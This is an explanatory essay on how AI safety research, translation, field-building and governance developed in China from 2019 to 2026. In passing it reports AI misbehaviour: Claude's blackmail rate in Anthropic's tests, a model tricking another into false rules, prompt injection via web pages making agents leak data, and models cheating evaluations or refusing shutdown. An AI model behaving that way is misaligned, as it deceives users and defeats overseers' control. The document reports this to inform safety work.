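A Chinese version of a conference paper would give very little to Chinese AI researchers, who publish in English and read it every day, or to officials and think-tank staff, who also follow foreign work closely. CAICT's 2025 safety report had authors from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, and ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, points out how many foreign sources it cites. These include a German cybersecurity centre's working paper on "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), an international list of ten weaknesses in language models, and Stanford's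 yearly AI Index. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had also read Bostrom by 2021.

Short public statements are also translated quickly. Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, writes that whenever figures like Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell give an interview, several Chinese outlets soon translate and analyse it.

Some technical writing is now translated into Chinese quickly too. On 8 May 2026 the American developer Anthropic published a post on training its model Claude to behave well. Anthropic found that teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than showing it examples alone. Ethical dilemmas totalling 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of artificial temptations. Documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the model's rate of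 blackmail from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. On 9 May Chunhao Zhang announced a full Chinese translation with notes in *Teaching Claude Why* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang had been just as quick in April with an Anthropic article on the economics of AI.

Machine translation now lets a Chinese reader get the gist of almost any English text immediately. The mistakes that remain are hard to spot because the prose around them reads well. A Chinese account of an AI conference in Paris, published on the portal NetEase, credits the event to a "Paris intellectual property organisation" (巴黎知识产权组织). The host was almost certainly the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, which shortens its name to IP Paris. The same text uses *zizhu daili* (自主代理), "autonomous proxies", for autonomous agents. It is unclear whether a person or a program made these mistakes, but a reviewer who knew the field would have caught both.

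The English version of the practitioner's reply to Liu is a useful test of machine translation, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced it and added notes on uncertain passages. The English is fluent, but the notes miss a pun. The author jokingly writes "Transformer", the design behind most language models, as 船司伏魔 (*chuan si fu mo*). Gemini's note gives "Ship's Master Subdues Demons" as a possible meaning and suggests the phrase may be sarcastic, but doesn't explain that the characters imitate the sound of the English word.

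A more serious error would send readers to the wrong book. In Gemini's translation, Liu takes his definition of alignment from *Human Compatible*, with a note that this probably means Russell's work. But the definition matches the introduction to Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, and Liu dates the book to 2020, the year Christian's came out, whereas Russell's appeared in 2019. The Chinese title of Christian's book is 人机对齐, "Human-Machine Alignment", which Gemini seems to have matched to the wrong English title. Better models will make fewer such errors, but someone still has to choose what is worth translating and check the result.

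The last objection is that imported texts make the subject look foreign. A critic writing as Lao Mein complained in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that posts on Chinese AI safety forums mostly repeated or translated Western concepts. Liu expresses a related suspicion in his article. According to GPT-4's summary, he traces alignment's popularity to a quarrel inside the American company OpenAI and suggests that the quarrel may have been a publicity stunt.

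How foreign a text looks depends a good deal on who presents it. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, both respected Chinese figures, endorsed Russell's book, but a forum post full of American in-jokes would never get such support. Leaving a text in English makes it look no less foreign and excludes people who might have objected to it. Liu took a definition from a foreign book available in Chinese and attacked the idea in a Chinese newspaper, and a Chinese engineer answered him. Such arguments make a subject less foreign, even when one side rejects it.

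Translation therefore helps working researchers least. It helps students in their first years of university more, since they may read English slowly and don't yet know which papers matter. It also helps people outside machine learning, such as philosophers, lawyers, officials, company managers and journalists, who need the argument more than the technical detail. Even people who read English well can use a Chinese text when they teach a class or write a memo, because they need Chinese terms their audience will understand. No study seems to have measured how many people in any of these groups took up safety work because of something they read in translation.

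### Teaching material and books written in China

By 2026 Chinese institutions were producing their own material, so students no longer depended on translations to learn about the subject. BIMSA, a mathematics institute in Beijing, offers *Safety of Large Language Models* to graduate students and engineers. The course starts with how language models work and how developers train them, then covers hallucinations and attacks on models. It also includes recent work on aligning models with human intent and values. It is more conventional than AGI Safety Fundamentals and has more about the faults of current models. NYU Shanghai's *AI Series* includes a short course for a wider audience, described in Chinese and English. It covers how critical AI safety is to humanity and which other human values matter in developing language models.

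Chinese scholars have also returned to the long-term questions that Zhao Tingyang raised. For WAIC in July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report in Chinese, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence). Its expert advisers came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national institute for electronics standards. They included Liu Yongmou, a sceptic about alignment.

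### Translation from Chinese into English

Ding has pointed out that far less is translated from Chinese into English, and Bit Wise finds that English-speaking audiences seldom engage with what Chinese intellectuals say about governing AI. This matters for safety because people who think nobody in China cares about a risk will see little point in negotiating over it.

Ding started ChinAI to narrow this gap, and he gave the whole of an early issue to Zhao's essay, as he does when he thinks a translation is particularly important. He was still translating in early 2026, when his readers voted for him to take on CAICT's safety report. He renders *anquan* as "safety/security" in the title, which is clumsy but keeps both meanings. For 价值对齐失效, which the report lists among the unknown risks of fast-improving models, he writes "value alignment lapses". "Failure" would be stronger and perhaps closer,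 since engineers use *shixiao* (失效) for a part that has stopped working.

A translator who knows the subject can also check what he translates. The CAICT report describes a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek's model tricked ChatGPT into accepting false rules, but Ding thinks it was ordinary chess. More importantly, he noticed that CAICT's safety tests in April 2024 covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations. An English reader with only a machine translation of the 2025 report would have no reason to suspect that the earlier tests were broader.

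Concordia AI began its English newsletter in August 2023. By then it had set up a website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI*, with translations of writing on AI risk by Zeng Yi and other leading Chinese thinkers. For Stanford's DigiChina project, it also led the translation of a model AI law drafted by Chinese legal scholars. The draft had no official standing, and DigiChina also published comments by invited scholars that helped English readers judge its importance.

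ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter on China and technology, mostly translates discussions about the industry. *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is its English version of a Beijing event on 10 January where leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. The advertised topics, which don't include safety, are competition with the United States, open and closed models, business models and where AI is heading.

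These translators choose their texts for different reasons, so each gives a different impression of China. Concordia AI promotes AI safety and looks for Chinese statements about extreme risks. An English reader who read only its website could easily overestimate how much Chinese experts worry about such risks, while a reader of ChinaTalk's panel might conclude that the companies hardly think about them. The CAICT report falls between the two. It mentions failures of alignment, but Ding's notes on the first half are mostly about more familiar problems, such as jailbreaks, criminal misuse of open models, false answers and low-quality AI content on news sites.

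## The first organisations, lectures and fellowships, and the dispute over their results, 2019 to 2023

Before 2023, only a handful of people were trying to build a community of Chinese students and researchers interested in AI safety or effective altruism. They ran lectures, an online forum and at least one student fellowship, and published very little about the results. In spring 2023, a critic writing from China claimed that their years of work had achieved nothing.

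### How Concordia AI began

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he traced his interest to his time at Tsinghua University in Beijing about ten years earlier. AlphaGo excited him, but he was more interested in the questions it raised about how to govern AI. He became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and studied how governments had handled earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2.

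Tse then returned to Beijing and worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from Chinese institutions, presumably the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. He says he founded Concordia, which he first called Concordia Consulting, "around that time". Its Chinese name, Anyuan (安远), combines the *an* of *anquan* with a word for "far".

Much of Tse's early work involved sharing ideas between Western and Chinese institutions. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, he wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter and advised several AI authors on publishing in China. The Charter is relevant to worries about an AI race because OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

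In 2025 Tse described three kinds of work at Concordia: helping to write standards and policy, helping laboratories and companies with their safety practices, and bringing together experts from different countries. Teaching students was not among them, although the early project that Concordia's staff described in most detail was educational.

### The lectures on alignment

By 2022 Concordia had finished what Kwan Yee Ng called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. One speaker was Rohin Shah, whose newsletter Xiaohu Zhu had translated. Two others, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Concordia also invited Max Tegmark, the Cambridge machine-learning researcher David Krueger, and Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*.

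Christiano, Steinhardt and Krueger were a good choice for engineers. Christiano had helped develop RLHF, so he could talk about methods that a student could try on an existing model. Steinhardt and Krueger supervised doctoral students and knew what a beginner might usefully work on.

All six speakers worked in the United States or Britain. China's borders were largely closed to visitors during the pandemic, so the speakers probably gave their talks by video. A student in Beijing could learn from them how people did alignment research in Berkeley, but would still have needed a supervisor nearby.

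Concordia doesn't seem to have published how many lectures there were, how many people attended or what any of them did later. The claim to be first also comes from Concordia, though there is no obvious earlier candidate.

### Tianxia's forum

In 2022 a forum user described Tianxia (天下) and Concordia as the main organisations in China for anyone interested in alignment, and offered to introduce people to both. It is unclear who founded or funded Tianxia, or whether it ran its own fellowship. If it did, the fellowship's selection process, length, cost and results don't seem to be public.

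More is known about its online forum, the Tianxia Forum. According to the application form, members needed about 20 hours' acquaintance with existential risk and with global priorities research, the study of which problems most deserve attention. They also had to be at least moderately fluent in Mandarin or spend at least a fifth of their working time on China. Applicants could write in English or Chinese and expect a reply within a couple of weeks.

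The forum suited people already committed to the subject, but it was a poor way to find new ones. An engineering student in Wuhan who had just read her first translated article would not have qualified, though an American analyst who studied China but spoke no Mandarin might have. Privacy helped because a group with foreign links draws less attention when it doesn't meet in public, and members could assume that everyone had done some reading. But outsiders couldn't see Tianxia's work and could easily suspect that it did little.

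AGI also had a domestic audience. An annual Chinese conference on general AI had met six times before 2022 and drew on computer science, philosophy, law, medicine and other subjects. But its organisers wanted to promote AGI and said little about making it safe.

### A student fellowship in Shanghai

In September 2022 a student at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese and American university, started the Arete Fellowship, an eight-week discussion course with no paid research. The fellows read articles and watched videos about effective altruism, with a new topic each week, and met to discuss them. The founder left the movement's vocabulary out of the advertisements and took advice on the group's name, email addresses and meeting places.

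The course ran for two semesters. In the second, 12 students took part, 9 attended fully, and 11 said they would definitely recommend it. According to the founder, about four made a full or trial pledge to give part of their income to charity, about three later attended effective altruism conferences, and about three decided to become vegetarian. One was strongly considering a career in AI safety. These figures are rough because the exit survey went out after the school year ended and few fellows answered it.

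One in twelve would be a good result for a general course, especially one with so little on AI that a fellow asked for more. But considering a career is an early step, and the founder did not report whether the student went further. The cost of the course is also unknown, though a student-run reading group needs little money.

The fellowship paused indefinitely because of trouble getting official approval and keeping organisers, not because of a lack of interest. The founder wanted approval for a student club, but the group's close ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford raised concerns about foreign influence. The university pressed the organisers to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club. Organisers also kept leaving for semesters abroad. Some fellows were willing to take over, but the founder advised them to reconsider, partly because they might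 present the ideas badly and partly because of the political risk to them.

### Where the money came from

The best-documented grant for talent work in China supported one organiser, Ashley Lin. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chose her for the 2022 cohort of its Century Fellowship. The funder is a large American organisation close to effective altruism, and the two-year fellowship supports people early in their careers who want to work on problems that could shape the long-term future. Lin worked on finding and training talented people around the world, with a focus on India and China. She had previously run online cultural exchanges for more than 1,000 students from over 35 countries.

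Open Philanthropy recommended $1,889,027 over two years for the cohort. The total excludes outside funding, and the Atlas Fellowship funded Lin's fellowship, so none of the total should be counted as money for Chinese students. Lin had co-founded Atlas, which gave talented secondary-school students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and an 11-day programme. How much she received, how she divided her time between India and China, and how many Chinese students she reached don't seem to be public.

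Two other funders supported many AI safety projects in these years. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals and small groups. The FTX Future Fund promised very large sums in 2022 but closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. It is unclear whether either gave money to student programmes in China, or how much. China's rules on foreign non-profit groups gave organisers good reason not to advertise foreign grants, but without figures, outsiders cannot compare what the programmes cost with what they achieved.

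### Lao Mein's criticism

Lao Mein, who had worked for small companies in China, wrote from there on LessWrong, an English-language forum that has long discussed the dangers of AI. In April 2023, some of its readers took new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein thought this was naive, because a government can regulate nuclear power at home without wanting to give up nuclear weapons.

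He was just as blunt about the people trying to build a safety community. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, he wrote that Chinese effective altruists had been trying for more than five years, "and I see no field". The forums he had looked through were used mostly by expatriates and people outside China, and most posts were in English. He considered Anyuan the only significant safety group, and said it did nothing except field-building. One reader, who had heard of Concordia and Tianxia, asked whether Anyuan had a website, not realising that Anyuan and Concordia were the same organisation.

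Lao Mein knew of only one group doing technical alignment research, Xiaohu Zhu's CSAGI, and its founder was paying for everything himself. Someone from CSAGI replied that it was working on "ontological crises", the problem of what happens to a machine's goal when its picture of the world changes. Suppose a machine has the goal of making more carbon, which it treats as a basic substance. If it then learns that all matter consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, its new picture contains nothing labelled carbon, so it needs a way to decide which arrangements of particles count as carbon.

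CSAGI hoped to analyse such cases with model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make a set of statements true. Lao Mein recalled that Zhu had also mentioned bisimulation, a way of showing that two systems match each other step by step, which might help identify the part of the new picture that behaves as carbon did in the old one. The work is difficult and abstract, and CSAGI admitted that a lack of money and people was slowing it.

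Lao Mein guessed that the Chinese effective altruists hadn't paid for it because each side assumed the other would get in touch if money was needed. Another reader told CSAGI that they were interested in funding it. If so, a small community had failed to connect its organisers with one of its very few researchers. This fits Lao Mein's main explanation for the lack of progress, a shortage of people who understood both Western effective altruism and Chinese technical circles.

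He also thought effective altruism was a bad way to introduce the subject. Chinese people didn't find AI safety strange, he said. They found it interesting, thought about it briefly and forgot it, but altruism embarrassed them. In his account, people regard volunteering as naive, because anyone whose time was worth something would sell it, and they see little reason to give money away when they can remember being poor. In May he went further and called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China" in *AI Safety in China: Part 2*.

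### Paying researchers instead

When Lao Mein told his colleagues about the risks of AI, they usually replied that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid well. He therefore argued that funders should hire Chinese researchers to do technical work, preferably on a subject that others could easily understand, such as interpretability, and pay them more than the going rate. He thought their friends would hear about it and the field would gain prestige. He expected ten graduates in Shanghai working on alignment to do more for the field than ten expatriates in Beijing working on field-building.

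His salary figures were rough guesses. A competent graduate with enough machine-learning skill to be hired in the West might cost $30,000 a year or more, and the best graduates of the best universities over $100,000. A star researcher might cost a few million. At $30,000 each, ten graduates would cost $300,000 a year, the same as six Atlas scholarships. That excludes computing and, more importantly, supervisors. Ten unsupervised graduates would probably spend much of their first year working out what alignment research is. A star researcher could lead them, but would cost more than all ten combined and might know no more about alignment than they did.

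Readers raised other doubts. One pointed out that field-building elsewhere had attracted people who made no progress on the hardest problems. Another wasn't sure that AI safety was short of people, since nobody seemed to know what to do with more of them. Lao Mein answered that research results were only the secondary aim, and that because the Chinese government listens to Chinese experts, a group of respected researchers who took the problem seriously could eventually change policy. This answer is reasonable, because interpretability research can earn respect without solving alignment. But the research has to be good, which again depends on who leads it.

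He disliked the "vague purity tests" by which effective altruists hired only people who would never work on making AI more capable, and said Chinese researchers found them repugnant. The tests are a clumsy response to a real problem, which is that someone who joins a safety project for a high salary may leave for a higher one at an ordinary AI company.

Lao Mein was open about having something to gain from his proposal. He said he wanted to enter the field, had completed only one semester of graduate study, and planned to take online courses for a year before asking for funding.

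### What readers disputed

One reader complained that Lao Mein had given almost no evidence. Lao Mein made factual claims about a country of 1.4 billion people without linking to a newspaper, a survey or any of the forums he described. Much of what he said about Chinese attitudes came from his colleagues, relatives and friends.

Another reader, who had not lived in China since 2015, answered that such a large country contains many different views, and mentioned knowing many young Chinese people who cared about equality and altruism. *Sanlian Lifeweek* (三联生活周刊), a well-known Chinese magazine, had recently published an interview with this reader about AI safety. It had only positive comments and more than 100,000 views on WeChat, possibly many more, because WeChat stops showing exact numbers at 100,000. The interview is good evidence that a general Chinese audience will read about AI safety,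 although only a few people got in touch afterwards to express interest in it or in effective altruism.

The same reader thought it unfair to say that the field-builders were merely hoping for a field to appear, since effective altruism had been far less mainstream five years earlier, even in the United States. Someone else attributed the slow progress to a lack of resources, because only about ten people had been doing this work for a few years, and they were short of money and even shorter of talent. That would make poor results a reason to give them more help, whereas Lao Mein took them as a reason to try something else. Judging between these views requires knowing what the ten or so people had achieved with the money they had, and nobody in the discussion gave figures.

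Lao Mein and a reader also disagreed about altruism. The reader cited a famous Confucian line about worrying before the rest of the world worries, along with the party's constant praise for selfless service. Lao Mein replied that parents and teachers regularly take children aside to tell them that all of this is play-acting. He had also mocked a proposal to translate Harry Potter fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. The story had drawn many English speakers to LessWrong. A reader told him that a Chinese translation already existed and had fairly good reviews.

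In the discussion of his May post, one critic blamed the language barrier for nearly all of the inactivity and expected Chinese audiences to accept the arguments as readily as Western ones once someone presented them well. The magazine interview fits this view, as does an article on existential risk that another commenter and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in a Chinese academic newspaper in March 2023, after the newspaper approached them. But the language barrier wouldn't explain why Lao Mein's colleagues, who understood him, shrugged and went back to work.

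### How the claims look now

Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety and that fewer than 10 worked on technical alignment. Nobody could have checked this at the time. Concordia published a survey of the field in October 2023 and wrote in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* that it knew of no earlier attempt to cover the subject comprehensively. A reader who had taken a master's degree in data science at Tsinghua around 2020 remembered demanding mathematics but no mention of AI safety, which suggests that the subject had not reached ordinary teaching even at a leading university.

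Lao Mein's numbers also depended on what he counted. He wanted to start a field with interpretability, but groups such as Quanshi Zhang's were already working on that, so by his own standard part of the field already existed. His case was stronger if he meant research on goals and values.

Lao Mein also judged Chinese interest largely by effective altruist and rationalist forums. These were a poor measure, because the scientists to whom the Carnegie Endowment traces that interest didn't need an English-language forum. He dismissed statements in papers from Peking University, saying that Chinese scientists learn to write what Western journals want. That can't explain the 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues, which appeared in a Chinese journal.

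He predicted that China would still have no field in another five years if things went on as they were. In October 2025, two and a half years later, Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia had found about 31 groups in China with at least a few papers on AI safety. The description of Concordia as only a field-building group is also out of date. It now runs its own monitoring platform, and in August 2026 it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

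None of this proves that the early lectures and forums worked. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng said that discussion of frontier AI safety "really took off" in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Because of that change, Lao Mein could have been roughly right about the results up to April 2023 and still have made a bad forecast.

Lao Mein's claim about altruism is the hardest to judge. Concordia's 2023 survey of the field found that opinion polls on advanced AI in China were outdated, small and often imprecise. One poll suggested that both the public and AI scholars saw an existential risk from AGI but wanted it developed anyway, which is close to the indifference Lao Mein met at work. The founder of the Shanghai fellowship thought it wise to keep effective altruism out of the advertisements, which fits part of Lao Mein's view. But about a third of the fellows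 then made some kind of pledge to give money away, so the idea of altruism did not repel them. The fellows were a small, self-selected group at a partly foreign university, so their pledges are weak evidence about Chinese engineers in general.

He advised working on the problem without adopting the movement, and much of the later research seems to have done that. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) presents many Chinese safety papers as close counterparts of Western ones, on subjects such as self-replication, deception and models that behave differently when they detect a test. One paper begins with the gap between a model's surface compliance and its internal representations. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, called this a total cultural victory for LessWrong.

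## From scientists' statements to safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

The early lectures and forums could not give AI safety official recognition in China, and they offered almost no paid jobs. Recognition and jobs began to come from other sources soon after Lao Mein's complaint of April 2023. Well-connected scientists signed public warnings, the government joined an international summit on AI safety, and over the next three years universities, standards officials and companies set up new AI safety bodies. Some employ researchers or test models, while others mostly issue documents.

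### The statements of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Chinese academics and industry leaders, among them Zeng Yi, who had helped lead the work on the Beijing AI Principles, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the search company Baidu. The statement was not binding, but it was much blunter than the principles, which had only encouraged research on long-term risks.

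BAAI's conference in June included a dedicated forum on safety and alignment, co-hosted by Concordia AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google and begun to warn about AI, also spoke. Chinese engineers could now hear about the risks from people whose technical work they already admired, at a conference they had other reasons to attend.

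In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One of the main conveners was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In an open letter, the participants warned that uncontrolled AI development could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in the same proportion.

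The Bletchley summit followed in November. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, and China joined the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries in signing a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The earlier statements had come from individuals, but the Chinese government signed this one. Britain and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes at the summit, which gave Chinese scientists an example to copy.

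None of these events created a research job in China or required anyone there to test a model. China's rules on generative AI did introduce a testing requirement that year, but as Singer and colleagues explain, the assessments mainly covered politically sensitive content.

### How CnAISDA came about

At BAAI's next conference, in June 2024, several Chinese members of a panel on AI safety responded to comments by Max Tegmark, a fellow panellist, with enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. The following month, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. The decision listed this alongside pandemics and cybersecurity but did not specify which AI risks it meant, and the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Yao was more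 direct at WAIC that July, when he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Several groups then seemed to compete to become the national institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". There was no official announcement for months.

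CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. A more surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which belongs to the industry ministry and has done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among the safety specialists. They think forming a network also let the government avoid choosing among the rival groups.

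The leading figures were already influential. Besides Yao and Zeng, they include Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue had chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021 saying that AI must always remain under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, doesn't appear on CnAISDA's website but has been its main public champion. She described it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said it had government support, though it is unclear which part of the government she meant.

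In June 2025, when Singer and colleagues published their study, CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, which tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, had started with £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to be only in English. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the order in its English name.

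Some members test models, but they did so before they joined, so CnAISDA seems to have created no research posts or evaluation duties. It mainly gives Chinese experts a recognised body for dealing with foreign governments and institutes. Its launch document called for warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for more investment in safety research, but promised no money.

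### Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, is closer to the British model. According to Singer and colleagues, it works like a safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese AI models. It has also produced a set of tests for severe risks and a tool for checking the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

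The institute therefore does research and evaluation, although Singer and colleagues don't say how many people work there or what it costs. The Asia Society's report on WAIC 2026 describes a rough division of labour between Shanghai and Beijing. Shanghai AI Lab builds much of the technical tooling for testing models, while Zeng's institute and a Tsinghua policy institute focus on which risks to test for and how governments should respond.

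The Asia Society found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, whatever its skill at testing, could demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. The lab also trains its own models, so its rivals might hesitate to give it access to theirs.

### Agents and the standards working group

In early 2026 OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, spread rapidly in China. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the industry ministry warned of security weaknesses in February. In March the national computer emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the program leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that soon had more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

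On 20 March TC260 created its AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen. Previously, TC260's AI safety work was mainly done by a group that also dealt with other new technologies, such as quantum computing. The new group's tasks include proposing a system of AI safety standards. At its first meeting, Zhou raised the possibility of countries recognising one another's test results.

TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, were more conventional than Zhou's call to anticipate frontier risks. They covered security grading of AI applications, companies' security capabilities, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. Loss of control and biological weapons were not on the list, though work on agents and guardrails could help address both risks.

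The group's chair and four vice-chairs all have posts at other institutions, so forming the group did not in itself create new jobs for researchers. Its standards could still lead to new jobs, because companies need people who can show that a product meets the standards.

CAICT already tests models, and in February it added frontier risks such as deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. At least on paper, this reversed the narrowing that Ding had noticed in its published results for 2025. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when the rest would follow, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun work on another benchmark in response to concerns such as data leaks and false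 answers.

### Xi Jinping at WAIC

Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in 2025, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the conference reported. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote, for the first time in the conference's nine years. He spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of the risk in relation to AI specifically. He had raised it in January at a meeting of party leaders, but when discussing future technologies in general.

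Arcesati doubts that Xi necessarily meant what alignment researchers mean. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to use the term to include preserving human judgement and power as well. But Xi distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which may mean he was worried about flaws in the models themselves. An AI safety researcher at the conference told the Asia Society's Paul Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

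Xi called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency plans. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected this to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Xi introduced neither in the speech, and he announced no posts for safety researchers. He offered 5,000 training places over five years, but these were for people from developing countries and covered AI in general. The conference's main new institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, has 29 founding countries and also concentrates on helping developing countries use AI.

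### The third governance framework

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the work. The drafters included research institutes, companies and one of the regulator's technical centres.

A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, describes the contents in more detail. The new version treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk, grades risks on five levels, and discusses cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused orders to shut down. An appendix on agents says that each one should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve any high-risk action. When an agent is retired, its operator should cancel its credentials and end any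 processes still running. OhmyNews compares these rules to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses employees.

These are sensible precautions against loss of control, but the list of risks also includes threats to the state's ideology, and it classes foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a risk inherent in AI. A model that refuses to shut down would worry people in both the United States and China, so OhmyNews draws too neat a contrast when it concludes that the United States worries about technology escaping human control and China worries about it escaping the order of state and society.

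The framework is guidance and does not itself require companies to test anything. Its influence comes later, when officials turn parts of it into national standards and industries write more detailed rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates let the regulator keep its influence without rushing into new binding laws.

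### What the companies did

Companies began by signing safety commitments. Zhipu signed an international set at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax added their names in Paris. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published its own version, and 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

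They have published few test results since. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested other models privately. The count also starts well before anyone expected such disclosures, and presumably gives minor versions the same weight as flagship models. Even so, it suggests that public safety testing is not widespread.

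In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a department for alignment and preparedness within Seed, its AI research unit. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that Yan Lin heads it and answers directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. The existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models moved into it. Its work includes rules for model behaviour, alignment training, safety tests and monitoring, and it is meant to guard against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

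As well as moving staff between teams, ByteDance planned to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San José, California, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. The Chinese outlet The Paper called the new team the first separate department for safety and alignment at a leading Chinese AI laboratory. Other developers had mostly left the subject to their compliance staff. ByteDance said it made the change because safety and alignment would decide whether companies could use its models on a large scale.

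It is too early to tell whether other companies will follow. Tsinghua CISS, the security centre that Fu Ying leads, argues in an article that a consensus on safety is forming in China, citing recent remarks by the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The Asia Society's contacts at WAIC gave a less hopeful account, saying that companies already found the existing rules burdensome and gave little priority to loss of control.

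Smaller employers have also added jobs. In spring 2026 Concordia AI expected seven new staff to join over the following months, working in research, events, safety testing and other areas. Fangcun AI, a private AI safety company, has its own chief scientist and published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. A company like this benefits when others worry about safety, but it can also employ researchers without a grant.

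### Did the scientists persuade the state?

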